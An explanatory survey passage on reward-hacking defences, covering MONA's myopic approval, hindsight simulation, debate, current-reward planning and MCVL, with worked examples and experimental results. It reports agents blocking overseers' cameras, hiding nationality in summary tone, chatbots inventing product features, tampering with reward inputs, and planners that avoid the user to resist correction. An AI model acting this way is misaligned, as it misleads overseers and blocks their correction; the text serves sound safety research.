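rᴵ₁ + γrᴵ₂ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rᴵ_M + approval of the prospects beyond step M.

In the experiments, M = 1 is MONA, and an M that covers the whole episode is ordinary RL. A larger M lets the agent discover useful plans that the overseer would not have foreseen, but it also brings back any hack that starts and is rewarded within M steps. In the three-action example, M = 2 is enough to make Prepare the best choice again, because its initial score of 2 and the 25 that follows both count.

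Lowering the discount factor also makes an agent more short-sighted, but later rewards still carry some weight. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 20 that arrives ten steps later is worth about 7, whereas an agent with a horizon of ten actions gives it no direct weight.

Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect the agent's behaviour indirectly when M is greater than 1. Suppose M = 2. The first action gets credit for the reward on the second action, and the agent chooses its second action partly for the sake of the third reward. The third reward therefore influences the expected return from the first action. Farquhar and colleagues describe these dynamics as hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising the later rewards directly.

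The Camera Dropbox experiments varied the optimisation horizon M from 1 to 50, the maximum episode length. As M grew, agents first blocked the camera only when they started in positions where the hack took few steps. When M was large enough, they blocked it from every starting position.

The longest safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. In another version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the setup. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be before the agent learned it. On larger grids, both the hack and the intended task took more steps, but the pattern was the same. A designer of a real system wouldn't know how long the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

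### Noisy approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an ideal policy, but real overseers make mistakes. To imitate a worse overseer, Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of random noise added to the approval.

With very noisy approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to deliver any box. A longer horizon made up for this, since the agent could then find its own way to the hole. But if the horizon was too long, the agent blocked the camera. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at horizons in between, which Lindner put at something like 5 to 15 steps.

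As the overseer gets worse, the lower end of the range rises because the agent needs to look further ahead to make up for poor advice. The number of steps needed for the hack stays about the same, so the range shrinks. A better overseer therefore makes it easier to choose a safe horizon.

Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt, but called random noise fairly benign. Dangerous hacks tend to require a particular sequence of actions, and random errors are unlikely to favour every step. Systematic errors could be worse. If an overseer consistently overrated actions that happened to set up a hack, the agent would learn them even with a horizon of one step. Lindner expects such errors to be uncommon, but said this is an open question.

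The researchers also tried removing approval altogether. Without it, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. This fits MONA's design, in which the short horizon protects against multi-step hacks and the approval makes the agent competent.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

Increasing the horizon M does not always raise the agent's return, so a designer cannot treat the choice of M as a simple trade-off between safety and performance. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses once between an upper and a lower path, then receives three rewards. The upper path gives 1, then −10, then 100. The lower path gives −1, then 10, then −100.

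| Rewards the agent counts | Upper path | Lower path | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| First two | −9 | 9 | Lower |
| All three | 91 | −91 | Upper |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends up with 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends up with −91. The more short-sighted agent does better only because the path with the higher first reward happens to be the better one overall.

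The same kind of luck can lead an agent into a hack that is longer than its horizon. Suppose a hack takes ten steps and the agent looks five steps ahead. If the first five steps look good for an unrelated reason, the agent may take them. The remaining five then fall within its horizon, and it can learn to finish the hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for long hacks, and think it unlikely that an agent would stumble into a serious one.

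Ruling it out mathematically would require assuming that actions with very bad long-term results seldom look good in the short term. Lindner said the team found no set of assumptions they were happy with. Filan suggested modelling each reward as a small random change from the previous one, so that the first reward would be unlikely to predict the distant future better than the second. Lindner preferred this to the team's own ideas, but neither he nor Filan worked out the details.

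### Choosing the size of a step

Setting M = 1 limits an agent only if each step is small, since one large action can contain a whole hack. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely below the size at which one step could have an unacceptably dangerous effect.

Lindner suggested that developers might let a research agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. To choose the interval, they would need to study how quickly the agent could cause serious harm or set up a plan they couldn't recover from, and measure how well their overseers judge work over different lengths of time. Better oversight would allow longer intervals, but a more capable agent can do more in each one. Farquhar and colleagues warn that for strongly superhuman systems the safe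 interval might have to be very short.

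## How the approval score is produced: prediction, simulation or observed outcomes

MONA stops the training algorithm from crediting an action with later rewards, but the approval score can still include them. Suppose the overseer in the three-action example waits until both steps are over and then scores the first action by the total feedback. Training is still myopic, because it uses only that action's score. But Prepare scores 27 and Work scores 10, so the agent learns to corrupt its feedback just as it would under ordinary RL.

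For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues require approval to be a prediction, which excludes several common ways of scoring steps automatically. In Monte Carlo estimation, for example, a language model finishes a problem many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses this method and lists seven earlier works that do too. One of their reasons is to avoid reward hacking, since a model can learn to exploit a separately trained scorer.

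Outcomes can also be used to train the scorer. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train a model to label each step of a solution and then predict whether the final answer is right. Only the final prediction earns reward, so the model learns step labels that help it predict the outcome. This works for problems with a known answer that nobody can alter. If an agent could corrupt the outcome, the scorer might learn to approve the steps that led to the corruption.

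### Six ways to score an action

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The order is their judgement, and they leave it to others to test the whole range.

In the most cautious method, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action, and approves the action if it would help. The agent gains nothing by starting a hack that the overseer would never finish, but it can still gain by making the action look more helpful than it is. This method is also the most restrictive, because the agent gets no approval for groundwork that the overseer wouldn't know how to use.

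The overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues used this method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than devising and executing one. With this method, the agent can also exaggerate its own ability to complete the plan.

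An overseer who can't predict outcomes well enough could delegate to a research team or a prediction market. The agent then gains from anything that raises the forecast, including a hack that the forecasters notice and the overseer doesn't. In the loan task, traders might spot a hidden hint about nationality in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. Farquhar and colleagues still count prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but the overseer must consider whether the forecasters share the overseer's aims.

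The overseer can also finish the task themselves, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and base the approval on the reward they achieve rather than on a predicted one. This prevents hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but the agent can still gain by nudging the overseer into completing one without realizing it.

If the agent finishes the task in the simulator, it doesn't need to influence anyone. With a perfect simulator, it has much the same incentives as in ordinary RL. An imperfect simulator offers some protection, because the agent has no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. Farquhar and colleagues note that a developer might as well use ordinary RL inside the simulator.

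In the most extreme case, the overseer lets the task actually run and calculates the approval from the rewards that follow. This is equivalent to ordinary RL, so the agent has its full incentive to influence later rewards.

In the three-action example, Work always scores 10 over the two steps, so the agent chooses Prepare only if it scores more than that:

| How the overseer scores the first action | Score for Prepare |
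|---|---|
| Predicts how well they would finish the work | 7 |
| Predicts how well the agent would finish the work | 7 |
| Asks a stronger predictor | 7 if it forecasts the quality of the work, 27 if it forecasts the feedback |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | 27 if the simulator includes the feedback channel, otherwise 7 |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | 27 if the simulator includes the feedback channel, otherwise 7 |
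| Observes the real feedback | 27 |

The two kinds of simulation give the same scores here because Prepare is useful no matter who acts next. They would differ for the camera-blocking hack in Camera Dropbox, which is useful only if someone then delivers a second box. An honest overseer wouldn't deliver that box, but the agent could.

### A frozen decision-maker brings the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-based approval in their loan task. The agent still trained myopically and had to write a summary that left out the applicant's nationality. This time, a language model that didn't change during training read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary.

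The hack returned, as the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model responded to it. Swapping the nationalities, as in the main experiment, confirmed that nationality was causing the decisions.

A pair of summaries from the main experiment shows how such a code can work. One described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. The other described identical finances as leaving an English applicant very little disposable income. In the invented data, the right answer was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. Late in training, the ordinary RL agent also made some summaries more negative by dwelling on missing information, such as the applicant's credit history.

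The approval rewarded this because it depended on the frozen model's decision:

summary → frozen model's decision → reward for the decision → approval for the summary

Decisions average at most 0.4 points without nationality and 1 point with it, so hinting at nationality could raise a summary's approval by up to 0.6 points. Freezing the model prevented the agent from developing a code with its future self, but the agent could still learn how the frozen model reacted to different summaries.

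The same approval also rewarded honest improvements. In a separate test, a frozen model that made decisions from the MONA agent's neutral summaries earned only about half as much as the agent did, so clearer summaries might have helped it. An outcome-based score rewards clarity, which the nationality monitor did not reward, but it rewards information about nationality hidden in the summaries in the same way.

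Farquhar and colleagues call this set-up conceptually related to decoupled approval. It most resembles Uesato and colleagues' REALab experiment, which based approval on a reference agent's estimate of how well things would go after each action. In both cases, the score depends on how another agent would do after the action, so the agent in training can't raise it through its own later behaviour. But the REALab reference agent had learned from true rewards that bypassed the corruptible blocks, whereas the frozen loan model's reward came from data that favoured using nationality.

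The loan set-up also lacked the independent query that decoupled approval is named for. The frozen model read the summary it was helping to score, and the summary's tone directly affected that score.

Adding such a query would not have solved this. Even if the agent had written two summaries and received a score for only one, the frozen model would still have had to read the scored summary, and that summary's tone would have raised its score. The proof for decoupled approval assumes that this kind of query-dependent influence does not occur, so the experiment is not a counterexample to decoupled approval. It does show that keeping the agent's future self out of the score is not enough.

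### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Predicting outcomes instead of observing them avoids this problem, but the predictions have to be good. Heath tested whether imperfect learned models could replace the exact approval in Camera Dropbox without losing MONA's protection.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second, so a move rated 60% likely to belong to the intended behaviour and 10% likely to belong to the hack would score 0.5.

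| | Ordinary RL | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that the MONA researchers released, and Heath did not repeat those full training runs. The last column comes from Heath's own experiment, in which the agent never hacked but failed to do the task in about 88% of cases.

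Heath's runs with learned approvers lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, at most about 0.3% of the original training. An agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole has had little chance to learn to block a camera and then push in two boxes. The runs therefore can't show that learned approval prevents hacking, or that it makes agents incompetent, since longer training might have fixed the incompetence. Heath acknowledges both possibilities, and adds that most configurations ran only once and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Training with the same approvers for a million steps would be a much better test.

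Another problem with the design is that one of the classifiers learns to recognise the hack from labelled examples, so somebody must already know what the hack looks like. Longer training wouldn't fix this. MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need this knowledge, so an approver trained only on examples of good work would better match the situation MONA is meant for.

### The case for showing overseers the outcome

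Keeping outcomes from overseers makes them easier to flatter. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this is a serious fault in how developers train chatbots. A shopper who rates a chatbot straight after a conversation is partly rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation.

They propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. The shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A world model, which is a language model that predicts events, then simulates what happens, such as whether the television has the resolution the shopper wanted. Only then does the evaluator give feedback. The difference from ordinary feedback is in whose beliefs determine the forecast:

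foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what the world model believes without reading the conversation

The chatbot can influence the shopper's choice in both cases, but with simulated hindsight it can't influence the forecast of how that choice turns out. If a false claim sells the television, the simulated television will still lack the promised feature, and the chatbot will get a poor rating. The world model may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't steer them in its favour.

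Liang and colleagues tested this with small Llama models that advised simulated users on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was both the evaluator and the world model. For each setting, they collected 11,000 pairwise comparisons of conversations. The chatbot could see the features of three options, while the user had to ask about them. True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the choice failed to meet the user's requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,000 gave about 0.67.

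With immediate feedback, a Llama-2-7B shopping assistant received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model acted as its own world model, which supports the claim that the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate.

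The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with the help of Llama-3-8B assistants trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence against training on users' first impressions but weaker evidence against approval, because the overseer doesn't have to be the user. The simulated shoppers couldn't see the list of features, but an overseer who could see it would have caught the false claims at once. Liang and colleagues did not compare hindsight with foresight from such an overseer.

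Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is a single-step hack, which MONA was not meant to prevent, and they give the frozen loan model as a case where feedback based on outcomes creates a multi-step hack. For future superhuman systems, they think it is safer to keep approval based on foresight and to address flattery by improving the overseer's judgement.

The two experiments differ mainly in whether the outcome measure was sound. In the shopping task it was, because the assistant could raise its score only by helping people buy what they needed. In the loan task, using nationality improved the score on the data, so an accurate view of the outcome led to the hack being rewarded. Hindsight therefore helps when the overseer is easy to mislead but can recognise a good result, and does harm when the result itself can look better than it is.

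The shopping task also ended after one purchase, which left little room for a long hack. Liang and colleagues say that longer processes with several stages may need more adaptive simulation. Such a simulation would have to cover more of the world, which might include parts of the reward process that an agent could corrupt. In the three-action example, simulating the feedback channel raises the score for Prepare from 7 to 27.

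### Debate and other help for the overseer

Overseers who must judge without seeing outcomes may need help to judge well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that sycophancy comes from the preferences people express and would persist even with unlimited data. This favours supervision by explicit rules or by other models over simply collecting more ratings, though the analysis assumes an idealised training process.

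Farquhar and colleagues suggest that AI approvers could look for steps that show good reasoning or practical sense. They also suggest that the agent could explain why its action is a good idea before it receives a score. They warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely, since the explanation gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer.

Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which one model argues for a proposed action, another argues against it, and a judge decides how good the action is. None of them sees the action's effects. The opposing model might point out that a step only rephrases something the agent wrote 50,000 words earlier, or that a seemingly irrelevant passage could contain a hidden message.

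In one proposal, a judge learns to imitate a person's choices. The person sees a problem, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps, then chooses the better step after hearing a debate. The debaters learn to persuade the judge, and the judge's scores train the model that supplies approval. The person should prefer several steps they can follow to a single correct step they can't, to give the agent a reason to stay understandable.

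The agent may learn actions that impress the overseer but don't work. For modest tasks this may not matter much, because the overseer gets another chance at the next step. For example, if an assistant is booking a restaurant and an inattentive overseer approves of a click on the menu, the overseer can then approve of going back and clicking on the booking page. The assistant wastes a little time but still makes the booking. The problem is more serious if the agent is very capable, or if its reasoning is so long that the overseer loses track. Even then, a single step is probably easier to judge than the result of several weeks' work.

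Debaters that are copies of the agent might also collude with it, and debate takes a lot of compute. If an action is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each debate takes 10,000, the oversight produces a thousand times as much text as the agent. Larger actions would reduce this overhead but leave more room for a hack within one action.

The usual reason given for having a model judge actions rather than choose them itself is that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. A related proposal has a strong, untrusted model advise a weaker, trusted one. The strong model earns reward only when the weaker model approves of its advice, so it earns nothing for advice whose value the weaker model can't recognise.

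This protection lasts only while the weaker model isn't trained on outcomes. If developers also train it with ordinary RL, it will learn to approve whatever advice leads to high reward, including advice it doesn't understand. The same could happen to debaters or judges if developers trained them on which actions eventually succeeded. An overseer trained this way can bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks even if it never sees the outcome of the action it is scoring.

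Better judgement may also not be enough. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested and rejected the hypothesis that a better judge could adequately supervise language-model agents on open-ended, real-world tasks. In some domains, the limit seems to be the information the judge receives. The paper proposes giving the judge measurements from external systems instead of text written by models. It concerns supervision while an agent runs, not training, but a debate about an action faces the same limit if nobody involved knows the relevant facts.

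A compromise is to show the overseer only the immediate result of each action, such as the web page that opens after a click. This would prevent many simple mistakes and still give the agent no credit for later rewards. However, the overseer could no longer score an action before the agent takes it. If Press can alter the screen the overseer looks at, it can score 11 again, while Prepare still scores 2.

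## Agents that forecast outcomes and judge them by their present reward function

In current-reward planning, the agent does the long-range thinking instead of the overseer. The agent judges every outcome it forecasts by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by planning to change that function.

### The objective

Suppose the agent is choosing its action at step k of a task that ends at step m. As before, Sₜ is the state at step t and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at that step. An ordinary RL agent maximises the expected value of

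R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

while a current-reward planner maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The planner uses Θₖ throughout, whereas ordinary RL uses whatever settings are in force at each step. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent might do better if Θₖ were different, but none of its actions can change Θₖ, which was fixed before it acted.

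In the three-action example, the totals look like this:

| First action | Score for first action | Second action, by today's scores | Planner's total | Ordinary RL's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare | 2 | 5 | 7 | 27 |
| Press | 1 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

The planner chooses Work. Prepare would still raise the feedback after the second step to 25, but the planner compares its options using today's scoring rule, which assigns 5 to the forecast second step.

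To do this, the agent must be able to apply the scoring rule to futures that haven't happened. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call this query access to the reward function. Ordinary RL needs only the reward the agent receives after each step. Query access is easy to provide when the rule is a short program. When the rule is a person's judgement, the agent needs a learned model of it, and a model trained on corrupted feedback would predict 25 after Prepare, so the planner would still choose Prepare.

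Unlike an approval-based agent, a current-reward planner doesn't need anyone else to foresee its plan. Suppose the assistant could also spend its first step writing a script, which scores 0 but makes the second step worth 12. An overseer who doesn't see the point of the script would give it little approval, so a myopic agent would never write it. A current-reward planner would forecast a total of 12 and write the script. The scoring rule only has to give good work a high score when it appears in a forecast. But the planner can also find ways to reach results that the rule scores too highly, so reward gaming remains.

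### From self-rewriting programs to a theorem

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, while designing the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including its reward function, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. His solution was to judge simulated futures by the current reward function.

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that reinforcement learners would alter their surroundings to get reward whether or not this served their designers. Dewey proposed instead an agent that uses a utility function to rate how well things are going, based on its own record of actions and observations. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied agents that could modify themselves the same year. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) then proved that an agent able to modify itself has a best policy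 that leaves its utility function alone, though the proof didn't rule out equally good policies that change it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, closed that gap. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

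- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It types the command, and in the worst case cares afterwards only about surviving to enjoy the result.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may do so by accident and play badly from then on.
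- A realistic agent also uses its current function, but it foresees that a modified self would act differently. A self that is satisfied with any move would win fewer games, so it doesn't type the command.

Under the theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy it later switches to will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, but a learning agent might not know this.

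### Planning around a change, or ignoring it

An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, it might push rocks into the goal area, then remove them after the change to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this behaviour time-inconsistent and describe two kinds of current-reward planner that deal with it differently.

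A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will serve whichever reward function it has by then. It works out its best final action for every function it might have at that point, and then reasons backwards to the present. This gives its first action an extra way to affect its score:

first action → later reward function → later action → later state → score by the present function

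The agent can best use this path by keeping its reward function unchanged, so that its future self will pursue the same goal.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. It finds the plan that scores best under that function, takes the first action, and then plans again with whatever function it has at the next step. It forecasts the same outcomes whether or not its function will change, so it has nothing to gain by causing or preventing a change.

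In the grid, the settings start out wrongly favouring rocks, and a visit to the user corrects them. An ordinary RL agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Judged by starting settings of +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, however, two rocks and a diamond are worth only 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 for the rocks alone. Neither kind of planner therefore has a reason to touch the settings, but they treat the user differently:

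| Agent | Settings tiles | User |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Changes them | Avoids |
| TI-considering planner | Leaves them alone | Avoids |
| TI-ignoring planner | Leaves them alone | Doesn't avoid |

The TI-considering agent predicts that visiting the user would turn it into a diamond collector, which is bad by its present preference for rocks. It therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, although the user wants diamonds. The TI-ignoring agent passes the user if that is the shortest route, and collects diamonds afterwards. But it has no reason to seek the user out, so it may never receive the correction.

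The TI-considering agent, like the realistic chess player, protects its current goal whether or not that goal is right. This is why it behaves well in the chess example and why it resists correction here. Everitt and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that realistic agents would resist repairs to a faulty utility function. They added that an agent meant to learn its goals gradually might modify itself so that it no longer learns, and that an agent meant to explore might stop exploring.

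The TI-ignoring agent makes the same false forecast as the ignorant chess player. This helps a designer who wants to be able to correct the agent, but it also leaves the reward function unprotected from accidents. If a settings tile lay on its shortest route, the agent would have no reason to step around it. The agent also doesn't plan for goals it might receive later, so an assistant told to free up disk space could delete files that its next task requires. The choice between the two planners therefore depends on whether accidental changes or blocked corrections are the greater danger. Some existing algorithms may already behave like one of the two planners, and Q-learning is perhaps naturally TI-ignoring.

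Both results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the score it gives to a state does not depend on which function is in force at the time. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also provide no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change the function to learn from the user's reaction.

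An agent may have reason to change its goals if others can inspect them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced system might change its goals to become better at cooperating, making promises or resisting blackmail. For example, people may more readily believe its promise to look after them if they can see that it now values their welfare. The change could then be worth making even when judged by the system's original goals.

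Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the basic idea in another version of the grid, where the agent could push a word that determined whether rocks or diamonds earned reward. Diamonds earned reward at first, but rocks were more plentiful. A standard RL agent quickly learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-reward agent learned separate estimates of how many rocks and how many diamonds it could deliver, and acted on the estimate that matched the current word. It didn't tamper with the word and was much better at collecting diamonds. This agent was given a description of its reward function, so the experiment didn't show how an agent could learn one safely.

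### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent that plans with its current reward function gains nothing by changing that function, but it can still gain by feeding the function false inputs. The chess theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, because the agent's current function would count those reports as wins.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe the general problem with an imaginary delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An RL agent's reward is part of what it observes, so it can set the box to report a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so at the latest when its confidence that the box exists exceeds

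1 / (2 − average reward expected without the box).

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, being two-thirds sure is enough for it to use the box. Agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or that try to predict their observations, use the box too. An agent that seeks knowledge has a reason not to keep using it, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about.

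Hibbard proposed basing an agent's utility on its model of the world instead of its observations. In Hibbard's example, someone who cares about the happiness of dogs that are out of sight doesn't want any delusion that would hide the dogs' real condition. An agent whose utility depends on its best estimate of that condition gains nothing from a picture of happy dogs that it knows to be fake.

The designer must write such a utility function before the agent learns its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, to match against the model later. The match may fail, and Hibbard gives only two simple examples in which the approach avoids delusion.

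Everitt and colleagues examine the same idea in a grid where the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can cover them with fake diamonds, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Its observed reward is highest when it covers all four and walks to the goal area. Current-reward planning doesn't help, because the present function would score the fakes as diamonds in every forecast.

One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. A function that rewards only the exact sequence of moves that delivers the diamond would not reward fakes, but a designer who could write that function could program the moves directly.

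Hibbard proposed the other remedy, which Everitt and colleagues call belief-based reward. The reward function scores the agent's belief state, which is the summary of past events that the agent uses to predict its next observation. The fake diamonds in the grid can come off, so an agent must keep track of the real diamonds behind them to predict well. Taping up a picture therefore earns no reward if the planner scores predicted beliefs about diamonds.

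This works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. In a neural network, the belief state may be a long list of numbers whose meaning nobody knows, and a capable agent might seek beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's predictive model can also change, which changes what its beliefs mean. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist updates to its predictive model as well as to its goals.

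Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* surveyed earlier proposals and concluded that direct manipulation of reward remained unsolved for self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity. The later theorem partly addresses this objection by showing when an agent would leave its utility function alone. It doesn't cover false inputs, and the proposed solution to that problem still depends on a reward function that can interpret beliefs.

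### Checking each experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, apply current-reward judgement to learning instead of to planning each action. Their method, MCVL, wraps around a standard algorithm such as Q-learning. It treats every new experience as a possible modification of the agent, and lets the agent learn from it only if the result looks no worse by the agent's present standards. Each step works as follows:

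1. The agent acts and records a transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the reward is close to what its learned reward model predicted, it stores the transition without a check.
2. Otherwise, it copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates. One copy learns from the stored experience alone, and the other also learns from the new transition.
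3. It simulates the two resulting policies, π₀ without the transition and π₊ with it, and scores both with its current estimator, which stays frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition only if Ĵ(π₊) ≥ Ĵ(π₀), where Ĵ is the average score over several simulated runs. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.

The score for a run of n steps adds the rewards that the reward model predicts to an estimate Q of everything that follows:

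r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

Suppose the assistant has learned the true scores and then tries Prepare. After the second step it receives a reward of 25, but its reward model predicted 5, and the mismatch triggers a check. The copy that learns from this experience starts to favour Prepare, while the other keeps choosing Work. The current estimator scores the first copy at 7 and the second at 10, so the assistant discards the experience.

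The copies need many updates for this to work. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after a single update, but this didn't reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes what the agent does, and by the time its behaviour shifts, its estimates already favour the hack. Storing suspicious transitions with a large penalty also worked less well than discarding them. The penalties kept the copies from learning the hack, so the check no longer showed where new hacking experiences would lead.

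### The 2ε guarantee

Suppose the estimated return of each policy is within ε of its true return under the intended reward. The comparison between two policies can then be wrong by at most 2ε, which gives three guarantees:

- If learning from a transition would lower the true return by more than 2ε, the agent rejects it.
- The agent never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by more than 2ε.
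- If the agent accepts a transition, the true return of π₊ is at most 2ε below that of π₀.

Suppose Prepare would lower the true return from 10 to 7. With ε = 1, the estimates are at worst 9 and 8, so the agent still rejects the transition. With ε = 2, they could be 8 and 9, and the agent might accept it. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so small losses can add up over a series of decisions.

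When the simulation is exact, ε is at most

(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) × largest reward-model error + γⁿ × largest error in Q.

For the gridworld defaults, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this comes to about 15.7 times the first error plus 0.21 times the second. Each error is the largest over all states and actions, including the hacked states missing from the agent's clean data. The guarantee therefore assumes a limit on the errors in those states, which is much of what a designer would most like to know. However, the same estimator scores both policies from the same starting states, so many of its errors should cancel.

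### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three continuous-control tasks, in which the agent moves a simulated robot:

| Task | Intended behaviour | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | Keep pressing a cell that pays 5, moving the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is there |
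| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes that dry out at random | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | Flip a switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in one small region for a bonus of 50 |
| Ant | Walk forwards | Hit the ground hard at speed, setting off a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Run with the front end low, setting off another faulty sensor |

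In runs with 10 random seeds per method, the standard algorithms learned the hacks. On all seven tasks, MCVL finished with true performance comparable to that of an "Oracle" agent trained directly on the intended reward, though its average in HalfCheetah was slightly lower, within the margin of error. On the three robot tasks, MCVL also did far better than a policy that stopped learning after its initial training, so it wasn't avoiding hacks merely by not learning.

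A more common defence keeps the agent close to a policy known to be safe. In Rocks and Diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found no constraint strength, for any seed, that ranked the best honest policy above both the hack and the safe policy.

MCVL needs starting data without any hacking, because otherwise its reward model can't distinguish the intended task from the hack. For the gridworlds, the researchers removed the hack and let the agent practise in the safe version. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the bonus. In Box Moving, MCVL did no better than the standard algorithm without initial training, but 300 steps of initial training were enough for every seed.

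Much of the protection seems to come from this clean start. In another test, the researchers froze the reward model after initial training and let the agent learn from the model's predictions instead of the observed rewards, without checking any transitions. This method matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, however, 9 of its 10 seeds did worse than the worst Oracle seed, while MCVL stayed at the Oracle's level. Checking transitions therefore matters most when the starting data leave errors in the reward model.

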